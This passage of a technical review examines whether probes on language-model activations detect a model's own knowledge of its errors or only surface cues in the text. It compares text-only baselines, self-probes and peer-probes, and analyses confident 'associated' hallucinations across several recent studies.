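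In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained linear probes to tell ready-made truthful answers from hallucinated ones and got an average AUC of 0.95. As checks, they tried random labels, which gave an AUC of 0.50, and answer length alone, which gave at most 0.61. The length check is useful, but the random-label check is less so, because any probe would fail on labels that follow no pattern.

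Most of the signal in these probes came from one direction, the difference between the average activations for truthful and hallucinated answers. When Lee and colleagues applied this direction to 817 answers that one of the models had written itself, the AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A signal can therefore pass both checks and still depend on how the examples were written or selected. The direction may also have failed on these answers because activations differ when a model reads its own text.

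### Predicting errors from the text alone

A more direct test is to train a text-only baseline on the same labels as the probe, without giving it the subject model's activations. An early study by CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, came close to this. The researchers had people mark phrases in Llama-2-13B's output that the source text in the prompt did not support. On news summaries, their best probe had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.75, and the best detector that read only the text scored 0.68. However, they trained the probe on these annotations, while they used existing text-based detectors and adjusted only their thresholds.

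The probes also worked poorly on tasks they had not been trained on. Even within summarization, the summary probe scored only 0.17 on errors that people had planted, although the annotation rules for those errors were different. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that each probe may have learned confounds specific to its dataset, or that no consistent hallucination signal exists.

Seo and colleagues made the comparison with matching labels. They recorded the subject model's activation just before it answered a question, so that a classifier couldn't judge the answer by reading it. They divided the information in this activation into question-side information, such as the topic, which would be the same for any model, and model-side information, which concerns the subject model, such as whether it has learned the answer.

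To estimate how much the question side contributes, they turned each question into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. They trained a small neural network on these vectors to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The probe was a network of the same design trained on Llama's activations. They then repeated the test with training and test questions on different topics. The table gives the AUCs, with differences calculated before rounding. Explain is a set of requests for a longer explanation of a person, place or work.

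| Questions | Text encoder | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new topics, without yes-or-no and numerical questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

On ParaRel, an encoder that didn't use Llama came within 0.06 of the probe's score. Llama's accuracy varied widely across ParaRel's topics, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the topic. On new topics, the encoder fell almost to chance and the probe lost about half of its advantage over guessing. With the larger Llama-3-70B, the encoder similarly fell from 0.86 to 0.53 and the probe from 0.90 to 0.69.

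The probe's drop in accuracy on new topics is the best evidence here that it used surface features. A probe that detected a general signal of uncertainty should have kept most of its accuracy. The encoder's success is weaker evidence because it shows only that surface features were enough to predict many errors, and a probe could have reached the same score by detecting Llama's uncertainty. The drop has another possible explanation, since Orgad and colleagues found that models may encode truth differently for different skills.

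A much simpler measure transferred better to new topics. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel's new topics, this average had an AUC of 0.73, slightly above the probe's 0.70, although on familiar topics its AUC was only 0.69, far below the probe's 0.89. Llama's output thus contained information about its errors that the probe had not learned to use reliably.

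### What the subtraction measures

Seo and colleagues call the text encoder's score the Approximate Question-side Effect. They estimate the subject model's self-awareness by subtraction, where A stands for a measure of performance such as AUC:

A(model side) ≈ A(both sides) − A(question side)

On ParaRel, this gives 0.89 − 0.83 = 0.06. The difference is a reasonable measure of what the activations add for a classifier that already has the text, but using it to measure how much the model knows about itself requires assumptions that are probably false.

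AUCs can't simply be added. A useless signal has an AUC of 0.5, and two useless signals together still have 0.5, not 1. Counting only the part above 0.5 fixes this, but the two signals may also overlap. Suppose a measure of Llama's doubt had an AUC of 0.80 by itself, the text had 0.83, and both together had 0.89. The measure of doubt would add 0.30 to chance by itself, but only 0.06 to the text. Seo and colleagues describe their method as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides credit among several contributors. A full Shapley value would average the two figures and credit the measure of doubt with 0.18. The subtraction always counts the text first, so the text gets all the credit for whatever the two share.

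The encoder's score also limits how much the activations can add, because the maximum score is 1. If the encoder scores 0.83, the activations can add at most 0.17, but if it scores 0.58, they can add up to 0.42. Seo and colleagues suggest that the larger gaps on some of the refined question sets mean the probe uses more model-side information when shortcuts are weak. However, a lower encoder score can also widen the gap by leaving more room for improvement.

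The method also requires the small encoder to have no relevant knowledge. The encoder probably doesn't contain the answers to many of the questions, but the classifier attached to it learned from Llama's successes and failures, so it may have learned that Llama is weak on certain topics. The encoder may also represent roughly how common a name is, and a name that is rare in its training data is probably rare in Llama's. In both cases, the subtraction removes information relevant to what Llama knows.

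The opposite error is also possible. A small encoder may miss features of the question that Llama detects, such as how many separate facts an answer requires. The difference between their scores then includes Llama's better reading of the question, which isn't self-knowledge. Because the error can go either way, 0.06 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the model's self-knowledge.

### Dates, difficulty and length

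Some surface features are easy to miss because they come from how researchers chose their questions. Many studies mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ended. The model gets most of the older ones right and most of the recent ones wrong, so a probe that only responds to "2025" in the question can seem to detect knowledge.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses 784 questions to separate whether a question is about recent events from whether the model knows the answer. Some ask about obscure facts from before the cutoff, which the model could have learned but often gets wrong. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 62 percent of the well-known older questions, 33 percent of the obscure older ones and 20 percent of the recent ones. Simple features of the wording, such as the year mentioned, identified the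 recent questions with 95 percent accuracy.

The probe used Qwen's activations at the end of the question to predict whether the answer would be correct. It was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent for always predicting an error. But the best baseline without activations was right 80.0 percent of the time, using the question's subject, category, length, digits, capital letters and similar features. The category partly reflects how hard a person expected the question to be, so this baseline had some information from outside the text. Without the category, the best baseline was right 77.9 percent of the time.

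Among the obscure older questions, where neither the date nor the expected difficulty varied much, the probe did slightly worse than the text features, at 80.5 against 83.0 percent. With only 153 such questions, the difference is within the noise. So for Qwen, most of the apparent self-knowledge about correctness was also available from the question. But the probe beat the best baseline at predicting whether Qwen would refuse or give a wrong answer, at 89.4 against 82.0 percent, which makes sense because the model itself determines whether it refuses.

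Long texts can give a probe another shortcut. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models that write out long reasoning before answering mathematics problems. To find the step at which a solution can no longer be recovered, they had the model continue from many points in each failed solution. They defined the failing step as the first one from which the model reached a correct answer no more than 10 percent of the time, provided the same was true of every later point.

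These steps usually came about 70 to 75 percent of the way through. The researchers therefore compared their probes with a rule that uses only L, the number of steps in the solution:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

The rule picks the step a fixed fraction f of the way through a solution, where f comes from other solutions. With f = 0.75, it picks step 15 in any 21-step solution. A prediction counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the failing step. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained for this task had a hit rate of 0.463, compared with 0.469 for the rule, and did worse than the rule in all ten runs. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a different probe had a hit rate of 0.429, compared with 0.503 for the rule.

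Without the length rule for comparison, a hit rate of 0.46 would have looked like evidence that the activations mark the failing step. However, the result doesn't show that the activations lack this information. The labels are noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, and the software sometimes read activations from an earlier position than intended. Averaging five probes beat the length rule by 0.026 in one of two versions.

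On the easier task of predicting whether the final answer was right, Subhnil and colleagues found that a probe on activations did slightly better than a classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning. The probe had an AUC of 0.81 on both models, and the classifier had 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to the features raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.04. The features included how often the model checked its work or reversed a step. Frequent reversals may reflect the model's uncertainty, so a classifier that uses only the text can pick up some of the subject model's state if that model wrote the text.

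### When a cue is also a cause

Supporters of the subject-state reading can reply that probes often keep an advantage after these controls, and a large one in some models. Kazei repeated the tests on two other question sets, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best text baseline by 24.9 percentage points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B were 4.4 and 9.6 points. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the margin for the larger Qwen3-4B was only 5.8 points on PopQA.

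Llama refused many more questions than Qwen, but its probe doesn't seem to have been detecting only upcoming refusals, because the margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points when Kazei left the refusals out. When Kazei tested the probes on a different question set without retraining them, Llama's kept 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the more common class, while those on Qwen and Gemma 2 2B lost all of theirs. Kazei suggests this may be because a stage of Llama 3's training taught the model to refuse questions that it tended to get confidently wrong. Surface features may therefore explain most of what the probe detects in some models but little of what it detects in Llama.

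The other reply concerns what it means to control for a surface feature. A classifier can use a rare name in the text as a cue to error, but rarity may also cause the error, because a model trained on little text about someone has had little chance to learn the facts. Suppose a model was trained on thousands of pages about Noether and three about one of her lesser-known students. It would probably be less certain about the student and make more mistakes. A probe that detected only the model's uncertainty would therefore give claims about the student higher scores than claims about Noether, and so would a probe that detected only the rarity of the name.

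A text-only baseline can use rarity to predict a model's errors, including errors that occur because the model lacks information about a rarely mentioned person. A probe that reads the subject model's state well might therefore beat the baseline by only a small margin. None of these comparisons varied how often a person appeared in a model's training data while keeping the question the same, so they can't show how much of the link between rarity and error comes from the model's lack of information.

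A fairer test would compare claims that look alike but differ in what the model knows about them, such as claims about two equally obscure mathematicians, only one of whom the model can describe. Gekhman and colleagues did something similar when they ranked answers to the same question. Kazei's obscure questions are a rougher version of this test. Llama's probe beat the text baseline by 12.3 points on them, but the sample was so small that the true difference could be zero.

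Even if rarity is usually a good guide to what a model doesn't know, a probe that responds to rarity itself will wrongly flag facts the model knows well about obscure people, and it may miss confident errors about famous ones.

### Which controls the search-labeled probes have had

The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on Claude's verdicts worked within each common type of detail, and on medical questions and mathematics problems outside their training data. By contrast, the encoder in Seo and colleagues' work fell almost to chance on some new topics. The probes' results are fairly good evidence that they don't rely only on which topics tend to contain errors, but weaker evidence that they don't rely on rare names or unusually specific claims, which occur in medicine as well as in biographies.

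However, the main comparisons by Obeso and colleagues and by Prasad and colleagues did not include a text-only classifier trained on the same verdicts, so they don't show how much of the probes' success the text alone could explain. Such a classifier might do better here than in the question-answering experiments, because it could read the claim as well as the question.

An appendix to Kazei's work comes closest to the missing test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with web search, regraded all 784 of Qwen's answers. With these new labels, the probe predicted correctness 87.6 percent of the time, 9.8 points more than a classifier that used only the words of the question. With the original labels, the margin over the same kind of classifier was 6.0 points. Using a stronger model's labels therefore did not remove the activations' advantage. But this classifier was weaker than the best baseline in the main experiment,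 and the probe judged short answers before Qwen had written them, rather than claims in the middle of a long text.

The data for a better test already exist. Researchers could train a text encoder on the nearly five million claims that Gemini labeled, give it the same preceding text that Gemma had, and split the data by person and topic. They could then compare the encoder with the probe on claims of similar length, type and rarity. If the encoder performed as well as the probe, the simplest explanation would be that the probe relies on the text.

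If the probe outperformed the encoder, how to interpret the result would depend on the encoder's size. A small encoder might do worse because it represents the text less well than Gemma does, even if the probe uses nothing specific to Gemma. A large encoder would represent the text better, but it might also encode the fact that Noether was born in Erlangen, so the comparison would no longer test surface features alone. For this reason, some researchers instead compare the activations of two capable language models that process the same text.

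## Do a model's own activations predict its errors better than another model's?

Suppose two language models process the same text, and researchers train a probe on each model's activations to predict the first model's errors. The first model's probe is called a self-probe and the second's a peer-probe. If the subject-state reading is right, the self-probe should do better, because only the first model's activations contain that model's stored knowledge and uncertainty. If the labeler or surface reading is right, the two probes should do about equally well, because both models process the same words and both probes learn from the same labels.

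Two models of similar size should represent the text about equally well, but they may also share beliefs, because they have usually trained on many of the same web pages. If both wrongly store Göttingen as Noether's birthplace, a peer-probe could match a self-probe even though each detects only its own model's state. So equal performance is weaker evidence against the subject-state reading than a clear self-probe advantage would be for it.

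### Probes that judge other models' text

For probes trained on search-based verdicts, the main evidence comes from Obeso and colleagues. They trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested the probes on all five models' answers. A probe's AUC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model figure. Training on another model's answers also made little difference. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well after training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as after training on Mistral's own, with differences within 0.02.

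Probes on larger models did better on every model's text. This implies that a probe on a larger model can outperform a probe on a small model at judging the small model's own answers. Part of the reason may be that LoRA adds more weights to a larger model under the same settings.

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) used small models to check much larger ones. GPT-4o mini split each long answer into separate claims, and a system that searched Wikipedia or the web labeled them. The researchers then gave each claim to a Llama model as a standalone sentence and applied a probe to that model's activations. The table gives the AUCs for biographical claims, with a column for each model that wrote the claims.

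| Model the probe reads | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.726 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.625 |
| Llama 8B | | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.767 | 0.653 |
| Llama 70B | | | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.691 |
| Llama 405B | | | | 0.758 | 0.708 |

On claims by the 405B model, probes on the 8B and 70B models did slightly better than the probe on the 405B model itself, although the differences are close to the margin of error. On claims by the 70B model, the probe on that model itself led by 0.025, but the 70B model was also the largest one probed on those claims. Han and colleagues conclude that language models have "fairly universal representations of factuality", probably because their training data overlap.

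However, Han and colleagues' method puts the self-probe at a disadvantage. Even when a model read its own claims, it processed each one outside the original answer. If the model had become less certain because it had already invented two details earlier in the paragraph, the recorded activations would not reflect that uncertainty.

### Whose knowledge a peer-probe uses

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so they are the same whether the model wrote that text or is reading it. Suppose model A has stored Göttingen as Noether's birthplace and writes that in a biography. Model B, which has stored Erlangen, then reads the biography. B's activations at "Göttingen" may reflect the conflict with what B has stored. If a probe on B flags the claim because of that conflict, it has detected B's belief, not A's.

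Successful transfer is therefore compatible with the subject-state reading, provided the subject is the model that reads the text, and it doesn't have to come from the general features that Obeso and colleagues propose. "Born in Göttingen" is false whichever model reads it, so each probe could rely entirely on its own model's beliefs and still do well on other models' text. The best-informed model would then make the best reader, which would explain why larger readers do better. Another explanation is that larger models represent the wording and topic of a text in more detail.

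The model that generated a text may even be worse than another model at detecting errors in it. A model tends to generate claims that it rates as likely, so it will have assigned a high probability to many of its errors. Another model did not generate those claims and may assign them a lower probability.

Tasks that require little knowledge help separate the reader's knowledge from its general ability to represent text. Several groups have built probes that check whether a text contradicts a document in the prompt, so the relevant facts are available to every reader. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the activations of a separate "observer" model to detect such contradictions, whoever wrote the text. The probe reached F1 scores of up to 0.99 on news summaries with errors planted by a language model, and up to 0.84 on short stories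 whose endings contradicted an earlier detail.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) applied a similar method to answers written by six models. Probes on reader models of 3 to 14 billion parameters had AUCs that ranged only from 0.879 to 0.894. Removing one writer's answers from the training data lowered AUC by at most about 0.02. They did not test probes on the writers' own activations, so their results show that a separate reader is enough for this task, but not whether probes on the writers would have done better.

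Singh, Paudel and Roy tested a much wider range of reader sizes in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026). Their seven readers, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, had best AUCs between 0.814 and 0.837 on the same collection of document-based answers. Reader size mattered more in Han and colleagues' experiments, where the readers had to supply the facts themselves. On GPT-4o mini's claims, the AUC rose from 0.625 with the 3B reader to 0.691 with the 70B reader.

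One would expect this contrast if the probes on biographical claims depend partly on what the reader knows. It is only suggestive, because the tasks and the detectors differ. Singh and colleagues' detectors also used word overlap and a score from a separate fact-checking model. These inputs were the same for every reader, which would have narrowed the range.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared the activations of the model that wrote an answer with those of a smaller model that read it. They used each model's activations to look for the first token of each hallucinated phrase in Mistral-7B's answers to questions about supplied documents. The smaller model was SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Its activations worked better with the three classifiers that ruled out impossible sequences of labels, such as a hallucination that continues without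 having started. Mistral's worked better with the two simpler classifiers. The test included only 57 of these first tokens and one training run, so it doesn't establish an advantage for either model.

Transfer also does not show that a probe detects truth rather than a model's opinion. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases in which a model confidently endorsed its own wrong answer or rejected its own right one. Probes trained on correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. In all four models, a direction associated with the model's judgment of its own answers transferred between mathematics and factual recall, but the direction associated with correctness did not. Lu tested transfer between subjects within each model, but the same caution applies to transfer between models, because two models can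 share opinions, including false ones.

### Predicting whether a particular model will succeed

A more direct test of self-knowledge uses labels that depend on the model, such as whether Llama will correctly answer a question about Noether's birthplace. Unlike the label for "Noether was born in Göttingen", this label depends partly on Llama, so another model can answer the question correctly and still mispredict Llama's answer.

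*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* contains an early version of this test, using two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each learned to estimate P(IK), its own chance of knowing the answer.

On the 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average estimate was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was more confident about the questions it answered correctly, but by only about six percentage points.

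The researchers then trained each model to predict the other's success as well as its own. Both models predicted A's success equally well, each with an AUC of 0.863. B predicted its own success somewhat better than A predicted B's, with an AUC of 0.872 against 0.846. The researchers called these results mixed but encouraging, and found much the same on only the questions where the models differed.

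Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage in much larger models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the models saw only the question, Llama predicted correctly 77.6 percent of the time and Qwen 78.2 percent. When they also saw the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5 percent of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3 percent.

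The question-only result is weak evidence against self-knowledge. Llama answers about 78 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model's predictions. Accuracies this close to that baseline can't show much about which model had more useful information.

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned each model with LoRA rather than training linear probes, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its prediction. The results therefore concern what a model can be fine-tuned to output, which may differ from what a probe can extract from its original activations.

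Other results from the same work suggest that training on several models' successes and failures is useful. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. Given a question and its own answer, this version predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. The first version had eight times as many training examples, which may account for some of the gain. But examples from other models could help only if models' errors have much in common.

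### How agreement can hide a self-probe's advantage

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this similarity can conceal self-knowledge. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). They recorded each model's activations at every fifth layer on the last token of the question, before the model answered. They then trained linear probes to predict from these activations whether a target model would answer correctly. The self-probe used the target's own activations and the peer-probes used another model's, but both kinds were trained on the same labels about the target.

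On the full sets of questions, only Gemma's self-probe consistently beat the best peer-probe on facts, by about 0.02 AUC. Gemma's activations also predicted the other models' success well, so this advantage may not reflect unusual self-knowledge. For Llama and Qwen, peer-probes did about as well as self-probes. No self-probe had an advantage on mathematics.

Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. On those questions, a probe that detects whether the peer will succeed also predicts whether the target will, even if it has no information about the target.

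Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions, and two probes predict whether A will be right. The self-probe uses A's activations, and the peer-probe uses B's.

| Outcome | Questions | Self-probe predicts that A is right | Peer-probe predicts that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Both wrong | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Only A right | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Only B right | 100 | 40 | 50 |

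For a probe that gives only yes-or-no predictions, and with ties counted as half,

AUC = (1 + t − f)/2

where t is the share of A's right answers that the probe predicts to be right, and f is the share of A's wrong answers that it predicts to be right. Over all 1,000 questions, the self-probe has t = 380/500 = 0.76 and f = 120/500 = 0.24, so its AUC is 0.76. The peer-probe has t = 0.74 and f = 0.26, for an AUC of 0.74. On the 200 questions where the models differ, the AUCs are 0.60 and 0.50. An advantage of 0.10 on those questions thus shrinks to 0.02 overall.

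The gap in overall AUC would disappear if the peer-probe were slightly better on the questions where the models agree. With 330 and 70 in place of 320 and 80, its overall AUC would also be 0.76. Even then, only the self-probe would have any information about which model succeeds when the other fails.

### Scoring only the disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions but scored them only on those where the target and the peer had opposite outcomes. They didn't train on those questions alone because a peer-probe could then have learned to detect when the peer was likely to succeed and predict the opposite for the target.

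On these disagreement subsets, the self-probe beat the best peer-probe by a statistically significant margin in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The pattern was the same with small neural networks in place of the linear probes. The table shows the differences in AUC from an extended version that added Qwen-3-32B, a much larger model, as a target and as a peer. A positive number means the self-probe did better.

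| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5 percent, but this does not mean 0.05 AUC. It is the share of the peer-probe's shortfall from a perfect score that the self-probe makes up:

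share = (self AUC − peer AUC)/(1 − peer AUC)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the peer-probe's AUC was about 0.50 and the difference was 0.034, so the share is 0.034/0.50, or about 7 percent.

The same formula gives the approximate AUCs behind the differences. For the three smaller models, the self-probes scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on these factual questions and the best peer-probes about 0.48 to 0.56. The self-probes' advantage is consistent, but even they were barely better than guessing. Ashuach and colleagues expected low scores because models tend to disagree on borderline questions, where each is uncertain and its success is hard to predict. These averages also include early layers that contain little of the signal. Using only the best layer raised the three smaller models' advantages to between 0.03 and 0.08.

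Selecting only questions where the models disagree may also exaggerate the self-probe's advantage. Suppose a peer-probe detects whether B will succeed. B's success is a good guide to A's across all questions, but the disagreement subset contains only the questions where the two differ. In the example above, such a probe might predict success on 40 of the questions that only A got right and 60 of those that only B got right. Its AUC would be 0.40, so a self-probe with an AUC of 0.50 would appear to have an advantage of 0.10 even though it predicted A's success on those questions no better than chance.

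Something like this may have happened for Gemma on HotpotQA, where the self-probe's AUC was about 0.50 and the peer-probe's about 0.48. Even this explanation requires B's activations to contain information specific to B. If both models' activations reflected only the difficulty of the question, the choice of subset would favor neither. The result is still evidence that activations contain model-specific information, but the size of the difference is a poor measure of how much the target's activations reveal about the target.

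Ashuach and colleagues consider another objection, that harder questions might change the activations in a way that favors self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should affect all the probes equally, but the peer-probes lost more.

### Where the advantage appears

For factual questions, the self-probe had no advantage in the early layers. Its lead became reliable between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model and grew toward the later layers. This is what one would expect if early layers mostly represent the question's wording, which is the same for every model, and later layers increasingly represent what each model has retrieved from memory.

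Much of what the probes detected apparently came from the names and nouns in a question, such as "Noether" and "birthplace". Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that began "This text discusses" and then listed only the question's names and nouns. Probes on the resulting activations kept 54 percent of their performance above chance on Mintaka, 75 percent on TriviaQA and 74 percent on HotpotQA. As with the text-only baselines, a model's familiarity with a name and the name's rarity could both explain why these words help predict whether the model will know the answer.

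In mathematics, the self-probe had no consistent advantage at any depth. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, peer-probes were usually better, although each disagreement subset contained only about 140 to 220 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends mainly on a problem's structure, which any capable model can represent.

When the activation is recorded may also matter. Factual answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, but mathematical solutions could be up to 2,048. An activation recorded before the solution starts can't contain signs of an error the model makes in the fifth step. It is also the same for every solution the model might write to that problem, so a probe on it can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

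*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined activations after the reasoning had begun. Once the baseline included question difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning improved predictions across different questions only slightly, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The paper did not compare self-probes with peer-probes, so it doesn't show whether another model could have made the same distinction by reading the solution.

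Models also have an advantage when they explain their own behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help a second model predict its answers. For example, the first model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. The second then predicted the first one's judgment of a slightly different patient, with or without the explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, self-explanations corrected 11 to 37 percent of the errors that predictors made without them. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

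Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged access to how they make decisions, but they tested predictions of what a model will do, not of whether a claim is true. A model's own state is a natural source of information about its future behavior, and Kazei found that Qwen's activations helped more in predicting its refusals than in predicting its factual errors. For judging whether a claim is true, another model's knowledge may be just as useful.

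### From questions to claims in long answers

For a probe trained on search-based verdicts, the most important limitation of the disagreement test is that Ashuach and colleagues recorded activations before the model had answered. A hallucination probe normally reads activations at the claim itself, where both self-probes and peer-probes have more information. When the model writes "Göttingen", its activations may reflect a conflict with something it has stored, and Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signals at the words that determine whether an answer is correct. But the answer also helps the peer-probe. A peer that stores Erlangen can do little to predict which city the target will name, but once it processes "Göttingen", its own stored knowledge is enough to flag the error.

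The labels also differ. Ashuach and colleagues counted a factual answer as correct if it contained any accepted version of the reference answer, so "Göttingen, not Erlangen" would have passed even if the reference answer was "Erlangen". That rule makes some mistakes, but it doesn't require judging whether a search result supports a claim. If Claude tends to reject obscure details, a self-probe and a peer-probe can both learn to give such details high scores. This would raise both AUCs and make a self-probe's advantage harder to detect, as agreement between the models also does.

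Obeso and colleagues also didn't separate claims on which their models' knowledge differed from claims on which it was the same. The differences of 0.02 to 0.04 also reflect model size and the difficulty of each model's text, so a self-probe advantage as small as the one for factual questions would be easy to miss among them. Their table therefore neither provides evidence for model-specific information in search-labeled probes nor rules it out.

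Disagreement is harder to define for long answers, because two models asked for a biography of Noether will write different claims. Researchers could take the claims from one model's biography and question both models separately about each one, in several ways, to find out which facts each has stored. They could then give both models that biography, train a probe on each model's activations with the same verdicts, and compare the probes' scores on the claims where the models' stored facts differ.

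The self-probe would not necessarily do better in that comparison. If A wrote "Göttingen" because that is what it has stored, a probe that reads A's state accurately will miss the error, while a probe on a model that has the correct answer stored will catch it. It would be more useful to measure whether each probe's scores follow what its own model has stored, even when this makes the probe wrong.

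## What the probe says when the subject model is confidently wrong

If a subject model is confident that Noether was born in Göttingen and Claude, the labeler, rejects the claim, a probe that tracks the subject model's beliefs will miss the error, while one that tracks Claude's will flag it. Confident errors therefore help show whose beliefs a probe tracks, since the two kinds of probe would agree on most other claims.

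Confident errors are hard to test well, partly because experimenters must find out what the model stores without relying on the probe. The average score of these errors is also a poor guide because training on verdicts can raise the scores of both right and wrong claims, as in the earlier example of 100 strongly recalled claims. A more informative test is whether the probe ranks confident errors above correct claims that the model recalls just as strongly.

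### Errors that depend on the name

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025). They turned Wikidata facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth into unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B each completed 12,293 sentences.

A wrong completion can arise in at least two ways. A model that knows almost nothing about a Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland, a guess that depends little on her name. The paper calls this an unassociated hallucination. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. The paper calls this an associated hallucination.

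To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the attention heads from carrying information from the person's name to the place where the model writes its answer. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after blocking, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

P is the original distribution, Q is the distribution after blocking, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If blocking lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. If it lowers the probability only to 0.7, the divergence is about 0.01 bits. A large divergence means the answer depended on the name. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers.

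| Completions | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16 percent of LLaMA's errors, and they mostly concerned well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5 percent of completions were correct, 1 percent were associated hallucinations and 94 percent were unassociated hallucinations. Among those with the most page views, 52 percent were correct, 14 percent were associated hallucinations and 34 percent were unassociated hallucinations.

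### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of the two kinds of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of that kind. The table gives the detectors' AUCs on held-out answers.

| What the detector uses | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
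| Attention from the answer position to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For LLaMA, the AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated hallucinations and from 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. On associated hallucinations, the detectors that used the model's internals did somewhat better than chance, but the answer's probability and the person's fame did not. Fame didn't help because it correlates with associated hallucinations about as much as with correct answers. Excluding unassociated errors, about 17 percent of answers were wrong for the least-viewed people and 21 percent for the most-viewed.

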